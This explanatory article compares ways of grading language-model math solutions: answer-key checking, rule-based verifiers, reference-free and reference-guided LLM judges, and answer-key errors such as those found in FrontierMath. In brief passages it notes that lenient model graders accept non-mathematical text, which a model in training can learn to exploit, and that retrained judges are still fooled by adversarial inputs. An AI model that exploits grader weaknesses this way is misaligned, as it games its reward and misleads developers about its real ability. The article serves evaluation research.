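# Grading plausible reasoning versus checking answers when the answer is known

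## What are the ways to grade a worked solution?

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, solve mathematics and science problems by writing a series of steps and then a final answer. Developers grade large numbers of these solutions, both to compare models and to train new ones. Many of the problems have known answers, stored in an answer key, so a short program can grade a solution by comparing its final answer with the one in the key. Developers often instead ask a second language model to read the solution and rate how sound, how coherent or how faithful to the question it looks. The two methods measure different things and can give the same solution conflicting grades.

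A small counting problem makes the disagreement concrete. How many integers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or 3?

The sound solution begins with the 50 integers divisible by 2 and the 33 divisible by 3. The 16 multiples of 6 belong to both groups, so 50 + 33 counts them twice. Subtracting them once gives 50 + 33 − 16 = 67.

The double-counting solution also starts with 50 and 33, but it adds them and stops at 83. It can read just as smoothly.

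The rounding solution starts from the fact that four of every six consecutive integers are divisible by 2 or 3. It takes two thirds of 100, which is 66.67, and rounds to 67. That answer is correct, but the rule doesn't work for every range. For the range 1 to 7 it gives 5, but the true count is 4 (2, 3, 4 and 6). The rule fails only when the upper limit leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 6, so someone who tested it on a few ranges could easily conclude that it always works.

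### How each method marks the three solutions

Answer checking, also called outcome grading, looks only at the last line. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, writes it as a function that equals 1 if a checker finds the final answer correct and 0 otherwise. The sound solution and the rounding solution get 1, and the double-counting solution gets 0. (This assumes that the key is right and that the program reads the answer properly, which is usually but not always the case.)

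By contrast, the coherence rating in Microsoft's *general purpose evaluators*, a set of ready-made rating tools, measures writing quality "independent of factual correctness". The grading model receives the question and the response and returns a score from 1 to 5, where a 3 is a pass by default. The coherence template in Google Cloud's *Metric prompt templates for model-based evaluation* gives its top score only to writing with a seamless logical flow, expert organization and strong cohesion. All three solutions could score well on such a scale. The rounding solution might lose a point for its abrupt last step, which would rank it below the solution with the wrong answer even though its own answer is right.

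Prompt adherence, or instruction following, is how fully a response does what the prompt asks. Google Cloud gives a 5 to a response that covers every aspect of the instruction, and tells the grader to consider the intent of the request and explicit requirements such as length, tone or format. The prompt here asks for a count, and each of the three solutions gives one. A strict grader might hold that only the correct number fulfils a "how many" request, but it would then have to work out the number itself and would no longer be rating adherence in the ordinary sense.

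Step grading, also called process grading, marks each step of the reasoning. It is often done with a process reward model, which is trained to score individual steps. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) used such models to grade solutions and classed a solution as incorrect if any step scored below 0.5. In the double-counting solution, the bad step is easy to miss because the sum, 50 + 33 = 83, is correct. The mistake is to infer from it that 83 integers are divisible by 2 or 3. Likewise, the other solution correctly rounds 66.67 to 67 but wrongly assumes that rounding gives the count. A competent step grader fails both solutions, but one that only rechecks the arithmetic passes them.

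The terms used to describe good reasoning in a single step have several meanings. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, a survey of the field by Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), separates four properties. A step is grounded if it agrees with the information in the question, valid if it contains no error of logic or calculation, coherent if the earlier steps supply what it relies on, and useful if it helps to reach the correct answer. This definition of coherence is narrower than the one in the commercial rating tools, but it would not catch the double-counting error either, because every number in that solution has a visible origin. That solution fails only on validity. The rounding solution is also invalid, but it is useful in the survey's sense because it leads to 67. "Faithfulness" is even easier to misread. Some researchers use it for agreement with the question and the earlier steps,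 and others for agreement between the written reasoning and the computation that produced the answer.

Hybrid grading uses both the final answer and the reasoning, either by adding or by gating. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) used *adding*: human annotators gave up to 7 points for steps and 3 for the answer. The step score is 7 × M/N, where M is the number of steps the graded solution covers out of the N steps in a standard solution. Annotators then subtracted penalties for redundancy, for the first critical error and for lack of rigor. Suppose the standard solution to the counting problem has four steps: count the multiples of 2, of 3 and of 6, then combine the counts. Before penalties, the sound solution earns 10, the double-counting solution 3.5 (two of four steps, wrong answer) and the rounding solution 3 (no steps, right answer).

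A careful solver could repair the rounding idea by noting that the 16 full blocks of six up to 96 contain 64 qualifying integers, and that 98, 99 and 100 bring the total to 67. This argument is valid, but a literal step count would also give it 3 points out of 10. *CHECK-MAT* (2025), a study of machine grading for Russian school examinations, describes the same weakness in earlier educational software that compared students' explanations with a single model solution.

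*Gating* passes a solution only if it meets two requirements. For problems that end in a calculation, the grading instructions in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) require both a correct final answer and a fundamentally sound approach.

| Method | Sound (67) | Double-counting (83) | Rounding (67) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checking | pass | fail | pass |
| Coherence rating | high | high | high, perhaps a point lower |
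| Prompt-adherence rating | high | high | high |
| Step grading, done competently | pass | fail | fail |
| Hybrid by adding, before penalties | 10 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Hybrid by gating | pass | fail | fail |

### What the grader looks at and what it knows

The table sorts methods by whether the grader looks at the answer, the steps or both. Whether the grader has the answer key is a separate choice. Discussions of grading often conflate the two, as if a grader who reads the steps can't also have the key.

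The choice matters most when the grader is a language model. Such a grader is called a judge, a term that goes back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). The paper describes three formats: comparing two answers, scoring a single answer, and scoring with a reference solution. Comparing two answers is a weak test of correctness, since the better one may still be wrong. A reference-free judge is given only the problem and the solution, while a reference-guided judge is also given the correct answer or a reference solution. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the reference-guided form for factual tasks on which "the judge may not have reliable knowledge".

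Every combination of the two choices exists in practice. Google Cloud's *Details for managed rubric-based metrics* lists one judge that compares an agent's final answer with a reference and another that rates the final answer without one. *RefGrader* (2025), a system for grading competition proofs, reads the steps and uses reference solutions to build a marking scheme, which lists what a good solution must contain and the points for each item. Even a judge that rates coherence may be given the correct answer. In *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026), Pathak, Chen and colleagues gave their judge the question, the full solution and the correct answer, and had it rate faithfulness, coherence, utility and factuality from 1 to 5.

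Their results also suggest that such ratings are less distinct than their names. Across 54 pairings of a model with a set of problems, the ratings for faithfulness, coherence and utility had rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.98, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. Pathak and colleagues attribute this to the largely arithmetic problems, in which one error tends to damage several qualities at once. A judge that reported one overall impression three times would produce much the same pattern. A high coherence score from a judge with the answer key therefore should not be taken as evidence of what a judge without the key would do.

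### Two ways to be wrong

A judge that marks solutions correct or incorrect can err by accepting a wrong solution or rejecting a correct one. The true-positive rate is the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong solutions that it accepts. A perfect judge has a true-positive rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of 0%, while a judge that accepts everything has 100% for both.

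An experiment in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) shows why one overall figure is not enough. In one test, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, judged 500 of its own answers to grade-school word problems without the answer key. Of those answers, 94% were right. The counts below, calculated from the published percentages, show the model's verdicts when it could read the reasoning as well as the answer.

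| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 469 | 1 | 470 |
| Wrong answers | 26 | 4 | 30 |

The judge agreed with the key on 473 of 500 answers (94.6%), but only because it accepted nearly everything and nearly everything was correct. It accepted 469 of the 470 correct answers, a true-positive rate of 99.8%, and 26 of the 30 wrong ones, a false-positive rate of 87%. Tu and colleagues report accepted wrong answers as a share of all answers, which comes to only 5.2%, so readers need to check the denominator before comparing studies. The false-positive rate is a rough estimate because it rests on 30 answers. The judge was also weak by current standards and had to give its verdict without any working of its own.

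The same experiment separates the two choices described above by hiding the reasoning while still withholding the key. The judge then accepted 12 of the 30 wrong answers instead of 26, but it also rejected 112 correct ones.

Both rates depend on what counts as a correct solution. A judge that rejects the rounding solution has made an error if a solution only needs the right final answer, but not if its reasoning must be valid. Tu and colleagues want to assess answers, so they count it as a mistake to reject a right answer because of flawed reasoning. A strict judge can then look inaccurate simply because the experimenters scored it against a standard that ignores steps.

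### Why grade reasoning when there is a key?

The most familiar reason to grade the reasoning is partial credit. Answer checking gives the double-counting solution the same zero as a blank page, though half of its work is right. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which tests judges on human solutions, instructs the judge to compare the work with a reference and award credit for how far the student progressed. According to *CHECK-MAT*, the earliest automated mathematics assessment relied on computer algebra systems, which could verify that two final expressions were equivalent but not evaluate the reasoning behind them.

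Grading the reasoning can also show where a solution failed. Checking 83 against the key shows only that it is wrong, while the steps show that the excess of 16 is exactly the number of multiples of 6, which a teacher or developer can act on. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) give as their main objection to final-answer accuracy that it offers little help in diagnosing or debugging the process behind an individual solution.

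Critics of answer-only grading also distrust lucky answers, which are common enough on hard problems to matter in practice. A model may reach the right answer because the problem was in its training data or allows a shortcut, and a faulty step can do harm later if a student learns from it or a software agent builds on it. Pathak and colleagues found two models that both had 63.6% accuracy on a set of competition problems, but the quality ratings of the solutions each model was most confident in differed by 16.5 points out of 100. This suggests that accuracy missed a difference in solution quality, though the ratings came from an automated judge whose scores tracked those of human annotators only moderately well (a rank correlation of 0.73).

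The remaining reason is convenience. Essays, summaries and advice have no answer key, so developers who grade them automatically tend to use a judge. Google Cloud recommends starting most evaluations with its general-quality metric, which needs only a prompt and a response. A team that already runs such a judge on essays can run it unchanged on algebra, without using the answer key.

Partial credit, diagnosis and distrust of luck are reasons to read the steps in addition to checking the answer, and only convenience is a reason to read them instead. The first three are also not reasons to rate how plausible the steps look. Nwadike and colleagues argue for grading reasoning, but they want to check each step mechanically wherever possible, such as by verifying the arithmetic or running a proof checker. They treat judging against a marking scheme as a fallback that provides weaker evidence.

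### From grade to reward

The choice of grader also matters when the grade is used in training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several solutions to a problem, a grader gives each one a numerical reward, and training makes solutions with higher rewards more probable. In a common variant that Bista describes, each reward is compared with the average for the same problem. Answer checking gives the three counting solutions rewards of 1, 0 and 1, so training reinforces the sound solution and the rounding solution equally and makes the double-counting solution less probable. If a coherence rating gives all three a 5, training does not favor any of them, and if the double-counting solution reads slightly better than the others, training would reinforce it.

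## How reliable is checking the final answer?

The counting problem is an easy case for answer checking because its answer is one short integer. Other solutions end in a fraction, a set, a formula or a sentence. For these, the program has to find the answer in a long text and decide whether it means the same as the answer in the key. The key may also be wrong.

### How an automatic check works

The program first extracts the solver's final answer from the text, usually by looking for a fixed marker, such as a line beginning "Answer:" or a box around the result. The choice of marker can greatly affect the score. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026), a blog post, compares three checkers on the same 4,000 solutions, which Qwen3-8B wrote for MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The prompt asked for a last line beginning "Answer:", but the model had been trained to box its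 results and often did only that. A checker that searched for the requested line gave the model 18.6%. When the checker also accepted boxed answers, the score rose to 78.2%.

The lower figure reflects the model's failure to follow an instruction more than its mathematical ability. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) object that rigid text matching in general confuses the ability to solve problems with compliance with a format. Multiple-choice tests have the same weakness to a lesser degree. The checker in *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) searches the response for a letter and marks the response wrong if it finds none.

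Next, the program normalizes the answers by removing differences that carry no meaning, such as spaces, dollar signs and the commas in long numbers. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested four checkers on 4,990 correct answers rewritten in ways that can't change their meaning, so every rejection was an error. Counting only the forms that each checker is supposed to handle, the four accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Whitespace and punctuation caused most of the failures in Math-Verify, a widely used library. In its default configuration, for example, it accepted ½ but rejected ½ followed by a full stop.

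Those percentages are not error rates for real solutions, because models add stray full stops less often than Xin did. Math-Verify was also the third checker in the blog post's comparison, where it accepted 96.4% of Qwen3-8B's solutions, so it wrongly rejected at most 3.6% of them.

If the normalized answers still differ, the program can test whether they are mathematically equal. For example, a computer algebra library such as SymPy can check whether their difference simplifies to zero. The blog post credits this step with the whole rise from 78.2% to 96.4%, but Math-Verify also extracts answers differently, and better extraction may explain part of the rise.

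Another way to compare the two answers is to evaluate both as numbers and accept a small difference, but this can let wrong answers through. One of Xin's checkers allowed a relative difference of one part in 10,000. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the correct value was below 10,000, but accepted all 206 such answers when the correct value was 10,000 or more. Off-by-one errors are common in counting problems, and this checker would miss them when the correct count is large.

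When rule-based checks fail to confirm a match, a language model can compare the answer with the key. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) uses SymPy first, then string normalization, and then a model for the answers that remain. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, GPT-5.2 extracts the answer again before comparing it with the key. A model used this way is a reference-guided judge, but it assesses only whether two answers mean the same thing, not the solution.

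Developers add this step because plain string matching rejects pairs like those below. The blog post gives the first three, and *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the rest.

| Answer in the key | Answer in the solution | What it takes to match them |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.5 | arithmetic |
| √8 | 2√2 | algebra |
| (x − 1)² | x² − 2x + 1 | algebra |
| C(n, 4), in a textbook's notation | n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24 | knowing the notation for combinations |
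| π/4 | 45° | knowing that the question asks for an angle |
| 3 hours | 180 minutes | converting units |

A mathematically equal answer isn't always correct, either. If a problem asks for x² − 2x + 1 in factored form, a solver who answers x² − 2x + 1 has only repeated the question, but an algebra library that checks only for equality would accept it.

### How often checkers are wrong

Huang and colleagues measured error rates on 8,000 solutions to problems from four mathematics datasets. GPT-4o, given the correct answer, labeled each solution right or wrong. Two human annotators labeled 1,000 examples and agreed closely with GPT-4o (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers then ran three rule-based checkers on the solutions from one strong open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. They repeated the test on WebInstruct-Verified, which covers physics, finance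 and other fields. The table gives each checker's true-positive rate.

| Rule-based checker | MATH | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 58% |
| Math-Verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 47% |

The paper's main figure, that rules reject 14% of correct answers, matches the average for Verl, a verifier that mostly compares strings. The other two rule-based verifiers reject 7% to 8% on the mathematics datasets. All three do much worse outside mathematics, where answers contain more words and units. They also accepted a smaller share of correct answers as the solvers improved. Huang and colleagues attribute this to hard problems that only strong models solve, whose answers are harder to match.

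At least 99% of the answers the rules accepted on the mathematics datasets were correct. That figure is the precision, which can make a checker look better than its false-positive rate does. If 900 of 1,000 answers are correct and a checker accepts 810 of them along with 8 wrong ones, its precision is 99%, but it has accepted 8 of the 100 wrong answers, a false-positive rate of 8%.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites a measurement of both error rates on MATH-500. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A model-based checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. The review also cites an audit which found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct, and that most of these had been rejected because of differences in language, formatting or notation.

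A model used only as a fallback grades a higher share of wrong answers, because the rules have already accepted most of the right ones. Suppose 700 of 1,000 answers are right, and a rule accepts 630 of them and no wrong ones. The fallback then receives 70 right answers and 300 wrong ones. With the error rates of the MATH-500 model, it would accept about 59 of the right answers and 101 of the wrong ones. The reported score would rise from 63% to 79%, which is further from the true 70%.

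A better matcher removes most of this problem. Huang and colleagues tested small models, mostly of 7 billion parameters or fewer, on answers that Math-Verify had rejected. General-purpose models recovered only 49% to 59% of the correct answers in that set. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to compare answers recovered 86%, and 90% of the answers it accepted were right. In the example above, it would accept about 60 right answers and 7 wrong ones, for a score of 69.7%. On Skywork-OR1, the hardest of the four mathematics datasets for rule-based matching, adding this model to Math-Verify raised the true-positive rate from 87.7% to 97.6% and lowered precision from 98.8% to 98.0%.

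These results support the case that Yosef, Anschel and colleagues (2026) make in *Rethinking Math Reasoning Evaluation* for having a language model compare each answer with the correct one. They argue that symbolic comparison can't handle the many ways to write an answer, document its failures in two popular frameworks, Lighteval and SimpleRL, and report clear improvements from model-based matching. Larger models are probably good at this, since GPT-4o, by now an old model, agreed closely with human annotators. But their argument is for replacing the parser while keeping the answer key, so it doesn't support using a model to judge whether a solution is right without the key.

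### Why rules reject and models accept

A rule-based checker accepts an answer only if one of its rules connects that answer to the key. Programmers can't foresee every way to write a correct answer, so the checker rejects some correct ones. It seldom accepts wrong answers, because removing spaces or simplifying fractions can't turn 83 into 67. The main exceptions occur where programmers deliberately allow approximation, as with the tolerance that Xin tested.

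A language model gives a verdict on whatever it reads, and it can match equivalent expressions that no rule covers, such as 45° and π/4. But it can also treat a real difference, such as a lost minus sign or a missing second solution, as a matter of presentation. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which most of the solutions that model-based checkers disagreed on were wrong, which suggests that the checkers that accepted them were too lenient. Huang and colleagues found that some models accept even text with no mathematical content, a weakness that a model in training can learn to exploit.

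One exception to this pattern is AceMath-7B-RM, a model-based grader mentioned by Gupta and Joshi, which accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. They conclude that whether a checker is too strict or too lenient depends on what it tests and who built it, not simply on whether it is a program or a model. Still, when matching a final answer against a key, rules usually err by being too strict.

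### When the key is wrong

Even a perfect parser can misgrade answers if the answer key is wrong. The clearest case is FrontierMath, a set of several hundred mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI that typically take a specialist several hours each. FrontierMath avoids most parsing difficulties by having the model submit a short Python function that returns its answer as an object of a stated type, often an integer, so the grader doesn't have to search for it in prose. According to Epoch AI, a script then looks for an exact match or confirms that the submitted answer agrees with the known solution.

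On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch AI put the share with errors at 42% (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 2026). The new version, released on June 12, corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338 of the original 350. The errors affected 19 of the 50 research-level problems in Tier 4 (38%) and 128 of the 300 easier ones (43%).

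Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, assumed that 10% of the problems had errors. This was meant to be cautious, as Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%. On that assumption, the analysis concluded that about 20% of the problems were likely out of reach for the models of the time. An error rate of 42% undermines that conclusion, because every problem the models had failed to solve could in principle be faulty.

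A wrong answer in the key usually denies a model credit for a problem it solved. Less often, it rewards a model that repeats the problem author's mistake. Denied credit lowers scores more than it changes the ranking. If 42% of the answers in the key are wrong, the errors are spread evenly, and each denies credit for a correct solution, a model that can solve 90% of the problems scores 52%, and one that can solve half of them scores 29%. The stronger model still leads, but its advantage shrinks from 40 points to 23. The ranking can change when two models are close, or when the errors cluster in a field where one of them is strong.

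Incomplete answer keys can also cause correct answers to be marked wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that collected answers a model had supposedly got wrong, to use as deliberately bad training labels. Of these, 16.4% were actually correct, because the key left out a valid answer or the equivalence test had failed.

### Guessing

Even when the answer key and the parser both work correctly, a model can earn points by guessing, especially on multiple-choice tests. MMLU, a test of general knowledge, has four options per question, so blind guessing scores about 25%. Its successor, MMLU-Pro, has up to ten, and blind guessing scores about 10% on questions with ten options. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest would average 70% with four options and 64% with ten. An examiner can correct for blind guessing by subtracting the chance score and rescaling, which gives 60%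 in both cases. The correction is too small if the model can rule out some of the options before guessing.

Open answers are harder to guess, but guessing can still work. The answer to a "how many" question is often a small whole number, so a model can try 0, 1 or 2 without solving the problem. A blind guess is very unlikely to be right when the answer is a seven-digit integer or a matrix, although a solver can still reach the correct answer through unsound reasoning.

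### Which errors can be fixed once for everyone

A wrong entry in the key affects every model that attempts the problem, and if a normalization rule is missing, the grader rejects the same answer every time. Once someone notices the fault, a single correction removes it for everyone who uses the test. Anyone who has kept the old solutions can regrade them without running the models again. In the blog post's comparison, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 18.6% to 96.4% with no new text generated. If the correction changes the problem itself rather than the key, the models have to solve it again. Developers can also look for parser faults before any model takes the test, since Xin's method needs only a list of correct answers and an ordinary computer.

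Fixable faults can go unnoticed. Epoch's published estimate of the known errors was 2% when the true figure was at least twenty times higher, and confirming an error in a research-level problem takes an expert. Parser repairs can also go out of date when models change how they write. The blog post gives the example of a version of Qwen3-8B trained to write shorter solutions. After that training, the model's MATH-500 score rose from 18.6% to 85.0% under the simplest checker but fell from 96.4% to 93.0% under Math-Verify. Most of the fall came from missed answers rather than a loss of ability, because the shorter solutions often gave the answer on the requested "Answer:" line without a box, and Math-Verify missed many of those. A second extraction pass recovered 3.2 of the 3.4 lost points.

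Errors are harder to fix in a model that reads whole solutions, because they depend on the text of each solution. The model may reject a wrong answer in one solution and accept the same answer in another that presents it differently, so there is no single entry to correct. Further training only partly helps. Gupta and Joshi describe judges that researchers had retrained on inputs known to fool them. Newly found inputs of the same kind still fooled these judges in 8.75% to 31% of attempts.

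A model that only compares answers also has some of this weakness, but its developers can limit how much it reads. Huang and colleagues gave their untrained models only the extracted answer and the correct one. This removes the persuasive effect of the derivation, but it also hides context that might show, for example, that π/4 is an angle. A judge without the correct answer can't work this way, because the derivation is its main evidence.

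## Can a judge without the answer tell right from wrong?

A grader with the key can mark the double-counting solution wrong just by seeing that its answer is 83 and the key's is 67. A judge without the key has to notice that the multiples of 6 belong to both groups, and a model that notices this could probably have solved the problem itself. Judging a solution without the key therefore takes largely the same work as solving the problem, so the judge should be weakest on the problems it finds hardest.

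A simplified judge could work out its own answer and accept a solution only if the two answers match. On a problem that it solves 90% of the time, it would accept 90% of correct solutions. It would accept a wrong solution only when it made the same mistake. If that happens in 30% of its failures, it accepts 3% of wrong solutions. On a problem that it solves only 30% of the time, it accepts 30% of correct solutions and 21% of wrong ones, so its verdicts are weak evidence of correctness. It errs mostly by rejecting correct solutions. Real judges also get worse on hard problems, but they err mostly by accepting wrong solutions, so they are probably not just solving and comparing.

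### Early results

The first evidence is from 2023, when Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare two small models' answers to 10 mathematics questions. They ran each comparison with the answers in both orders, which gave 20 verdicts, and counted a failure whenever GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct.

| What GPT-4 did | Failures out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Compared the answers directly | 14 |
| Reasoned step by step first | 6 |
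| Compared the answers with a reference answer | 3 |

Twenty verdicts are too few for a precise rate, but the drop from 14 to 3 is large. GPT-4 had written the reference itself without seeing the two answers, so the gain came from solving the problem before reading them. Zheng and colleagues also describe an elementary problem that GPT-4 solved when they posed it separately but misjudged after reading wrong answers to it. A judge can therefore misjudge answers to a problem it can solve if it follows the solution in front of it instead of working independently.

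A reference answer written by the judge is only as reliable as the judge. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) reviewed the 40 GPT-4 reference answers for MT-Bench's mathematics and reasoning questions and found that 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

*LiveBench* (2024), a benchmark for language models, tested whether a model that struggles with a hard question also struggles to judge answers to it. On high-school competition mathematics and logic puzzles, the judges' error rates were far too high for practical use, though a more detailed prompt might have helped, according to the paper.

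### Judging follows solving

Krumdick and colleagues sorted each judge's verdicts by whether the judge could answer the question. They collected 1,200 answers from six models to 200 questions, of which 160 were new questions in business and finance, many requiring calculation, and 40 came from MT-Bench. Human experts marked every answer. Five of the six models then served as judges, and the experts' marks showed which questions each judge had answered correctly. The judges graded with no reference answer, with their own answer as the reference, or with a human-written one.

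The table shows how well each judge agreed with the experts when it had to pick the correct answer from a pair. The measure is again Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Judge | Judge's own answer to the question | No reference | Own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| | wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
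| | wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| | wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| | wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | right | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| | wrong | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, GPT-4o's agreement fell from 0.78 on questions it had answered correctly to 0.30 on the others, and Phi-4's fell to chance. With human references, GPT-4o reached 0.83 on the questions it had missed, so it could follow the answers well enough but had lacked the correct result. This largely rules out the possibility that agreement fell because the questions a judge gets wrong are harder, with answers that are difficult to grade for reasons unrelated to solving.

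The judge's own reference helped where its answer was right, which fits the 2023 finding. Where its answer was wrong, the reference usually lowered agreement further. This remedy therefore mostly improves grades that were already fairly reliable, and someone without a key doesn't know which case applies.

Choosing between a right and a wrong answer is easier than marking a single answer, which is the more common task when there is an answer key. When GPT-4o marked single answers without a reference, its agreement was 0.46 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on the others, with a margin of error of 0.14. The human reference raised agreement on the others from 0.16 to 0.81.

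A good reference can matter more than a strong judge. Krumdick and colleagues report that Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, can judge better with human references than GPT-4o does without them. The gap is widest on hard questions, where Qwen reached 0.63 on those it had got wrong and GPT-4o, using its own references, reached 0.16 on those it had got wrong. The two sets of questions differ, so the comparison is rough. On the questions each model could answer, GPT-4o with its own references did better than Qwen with human ones, 0.86 to 0.78.

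Correct references help the judges even when a model wrote them. For questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the researchers also gave the judges GPT-4o's answers, which experts had confirmed. Agreement was 0.61 with these answers, 0.69 with human references and 0.46 with no reference. It fell to 0.21 when the reference was deliberately wrong. A developer without an answer key can therefore have a model draft one, as long as someone checks it.

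### What judges do when they can't solve the problem

In experiments covering three languages, Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found that judges gave too much credit to incorrect answers. A judge that solved each problem and compared answers would instead become too strict on hard problems. Adding the reference answer changed as many as 85% of the correct-or-incorrect verdicts in some settings. A rate that high would arise if most of the answers were wrong and the judge had accepted nearly all of them. In a subset that humans also annotated, the changes generally agreed with the human verdicts.

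Judges are similarly generous outside mathematics. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 models, three of them trained specifically as judges, rate responses to 5,000 general prompts. The ratings varied from run to run and clustered near the top of the scale. The paper attributes this to judges seeing each response in isolation, where most seem strong. That would also explain why Qwen3-8B so readily accepted wrong answers in the experiment by Tu and colleagues.

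Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Calculation to Adjudication*, studied what judges respond to instead of correctness. They used eight open models as both solvers and judges on three sets of mathematics problems. The judge received each pair of solutions in both orders, without the answer key, and had to classify both, only one (and which), or neither as correct.

The best judge overall, Llama 3.1 70B, classified 90% of pairs of solutions correctly on grade-school word problems but only 61% on competition problems. The four best judges were right more than 95% of the time when both solutions were correct and had the most difficulty when both were wrong, a pattern that a tendency to accept solutions would produce.

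When only one of the two solutions was correct, judges sometimes picked it nearly 100% of the time if it came from a much stronger model than the wrong one, but often less than 20% of the time if it came from the weaker model. Stephan and colleagues conclude that judges favor stronger models even when those models are wrong, perhaps because stronger models write more convincingly. They also found that they could predict 70% to 75% of verdicts from simple features of the text, such as sequences of parts of speech, that carry no information about whether a calculation is right.

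This is good evidence that judges respond to style, but it doesn't prove that style causes the verdicts. The 70% to 75% would be less striking if one verdict were very common, since a predictor that always guessed it would also score well. The preference for stronger models may also have another cause. If a strong model fails a problem that a weak one solves, the problem may contain a trap that catches strong models in particular. A strong judge may fall into the same trap and accept the wrong solution because it would have given the same answer. The bias would then come partly from the link between solving and judging.

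Stephan and colleagues also tried to raise accuracy by having judges choose between two solutions, but this did not work reliably. They found it more sensible to have the judge solve the problem itself and then take the majority of the three answers. Both approaches use the same model, but when it solves the problem itself, the other two solutions can't influence its answer.

### How far the key repairs the judge

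Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested the value of the answer key by taking it away from more recent models. The main experiment used 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations and two fairly cheap models as judges, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort. Each judge worked from a marking scheme that contained the official answer, where the examiners had published one, and usually a list of criteria with points.

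When judges had the marking scheme, the choice of judge hardly affected the scores. It explained 0.2% of the variance, while the answer being graded explained 95.6%. The frontier models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 gave almost the same scores as the cheaper judges from the same two families.

Lin then regraded the answers to 12 of the questions, with parts of the marking scheme missing. Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than between judges.

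| What the judge saw besides the question and the answer | Reliability | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Official answer and criteria | 0.880 | |
| Official answer only | 0.888 | slightly higher |
| Neither | 0.628 | higher by about 7% of full marks |

Removing the criteria made almost no difference. When the official answer was also removed, scores rose and judges disagreed more. Judges also became worse at separating good answers from bad ones, but not on every question. On questions that a judge could check only against the official answer, the spread between the solvers' scores shrank to between 30% and 36% of its original size. On the mathematics question, the spread was 108% of its original size, which Lin attributes to a judge being able to work out the answer itself.

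That result comes from one mathematics question, and no human marked any of the answers. But there is good reason to expect it, because a mathematics problem contains everything needed to solve it, so a sufficiently capable judge can work out the answer itself. A judge can't do this for many other questions. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) describe an assistant that had to answer a question about building costs from three retrieved passages. It replied that the passages didn't contain the cost, although one of them gave a price range. A judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong in three separate runs, and it couldn't have found the error by reasoning alone. When it also saw the passages, it caught the mistake.

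On questions of this kind, a better judge makes up for little of the missing information. Kumar and colleagues compared three judges, the most expensive of which cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items the judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5. When the judges had to decide whether a source supported each claim, all three scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Showing the judge the answer also helped on questions with a single acceptable answer. But adding a reference summary of a news article undid most of the benefit of showing the judge the article, because a good summary can differ from the reference. Most mathematics problems with an answer key are like the single-answer questions, where showing the judge the answer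 helped.

A reference answer also helps judges that can't answer the question themselves. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) found that models that had answered a question wrongly still judged answers to it accurately once they saw the reference answer, and showed little sign of favoring their own.

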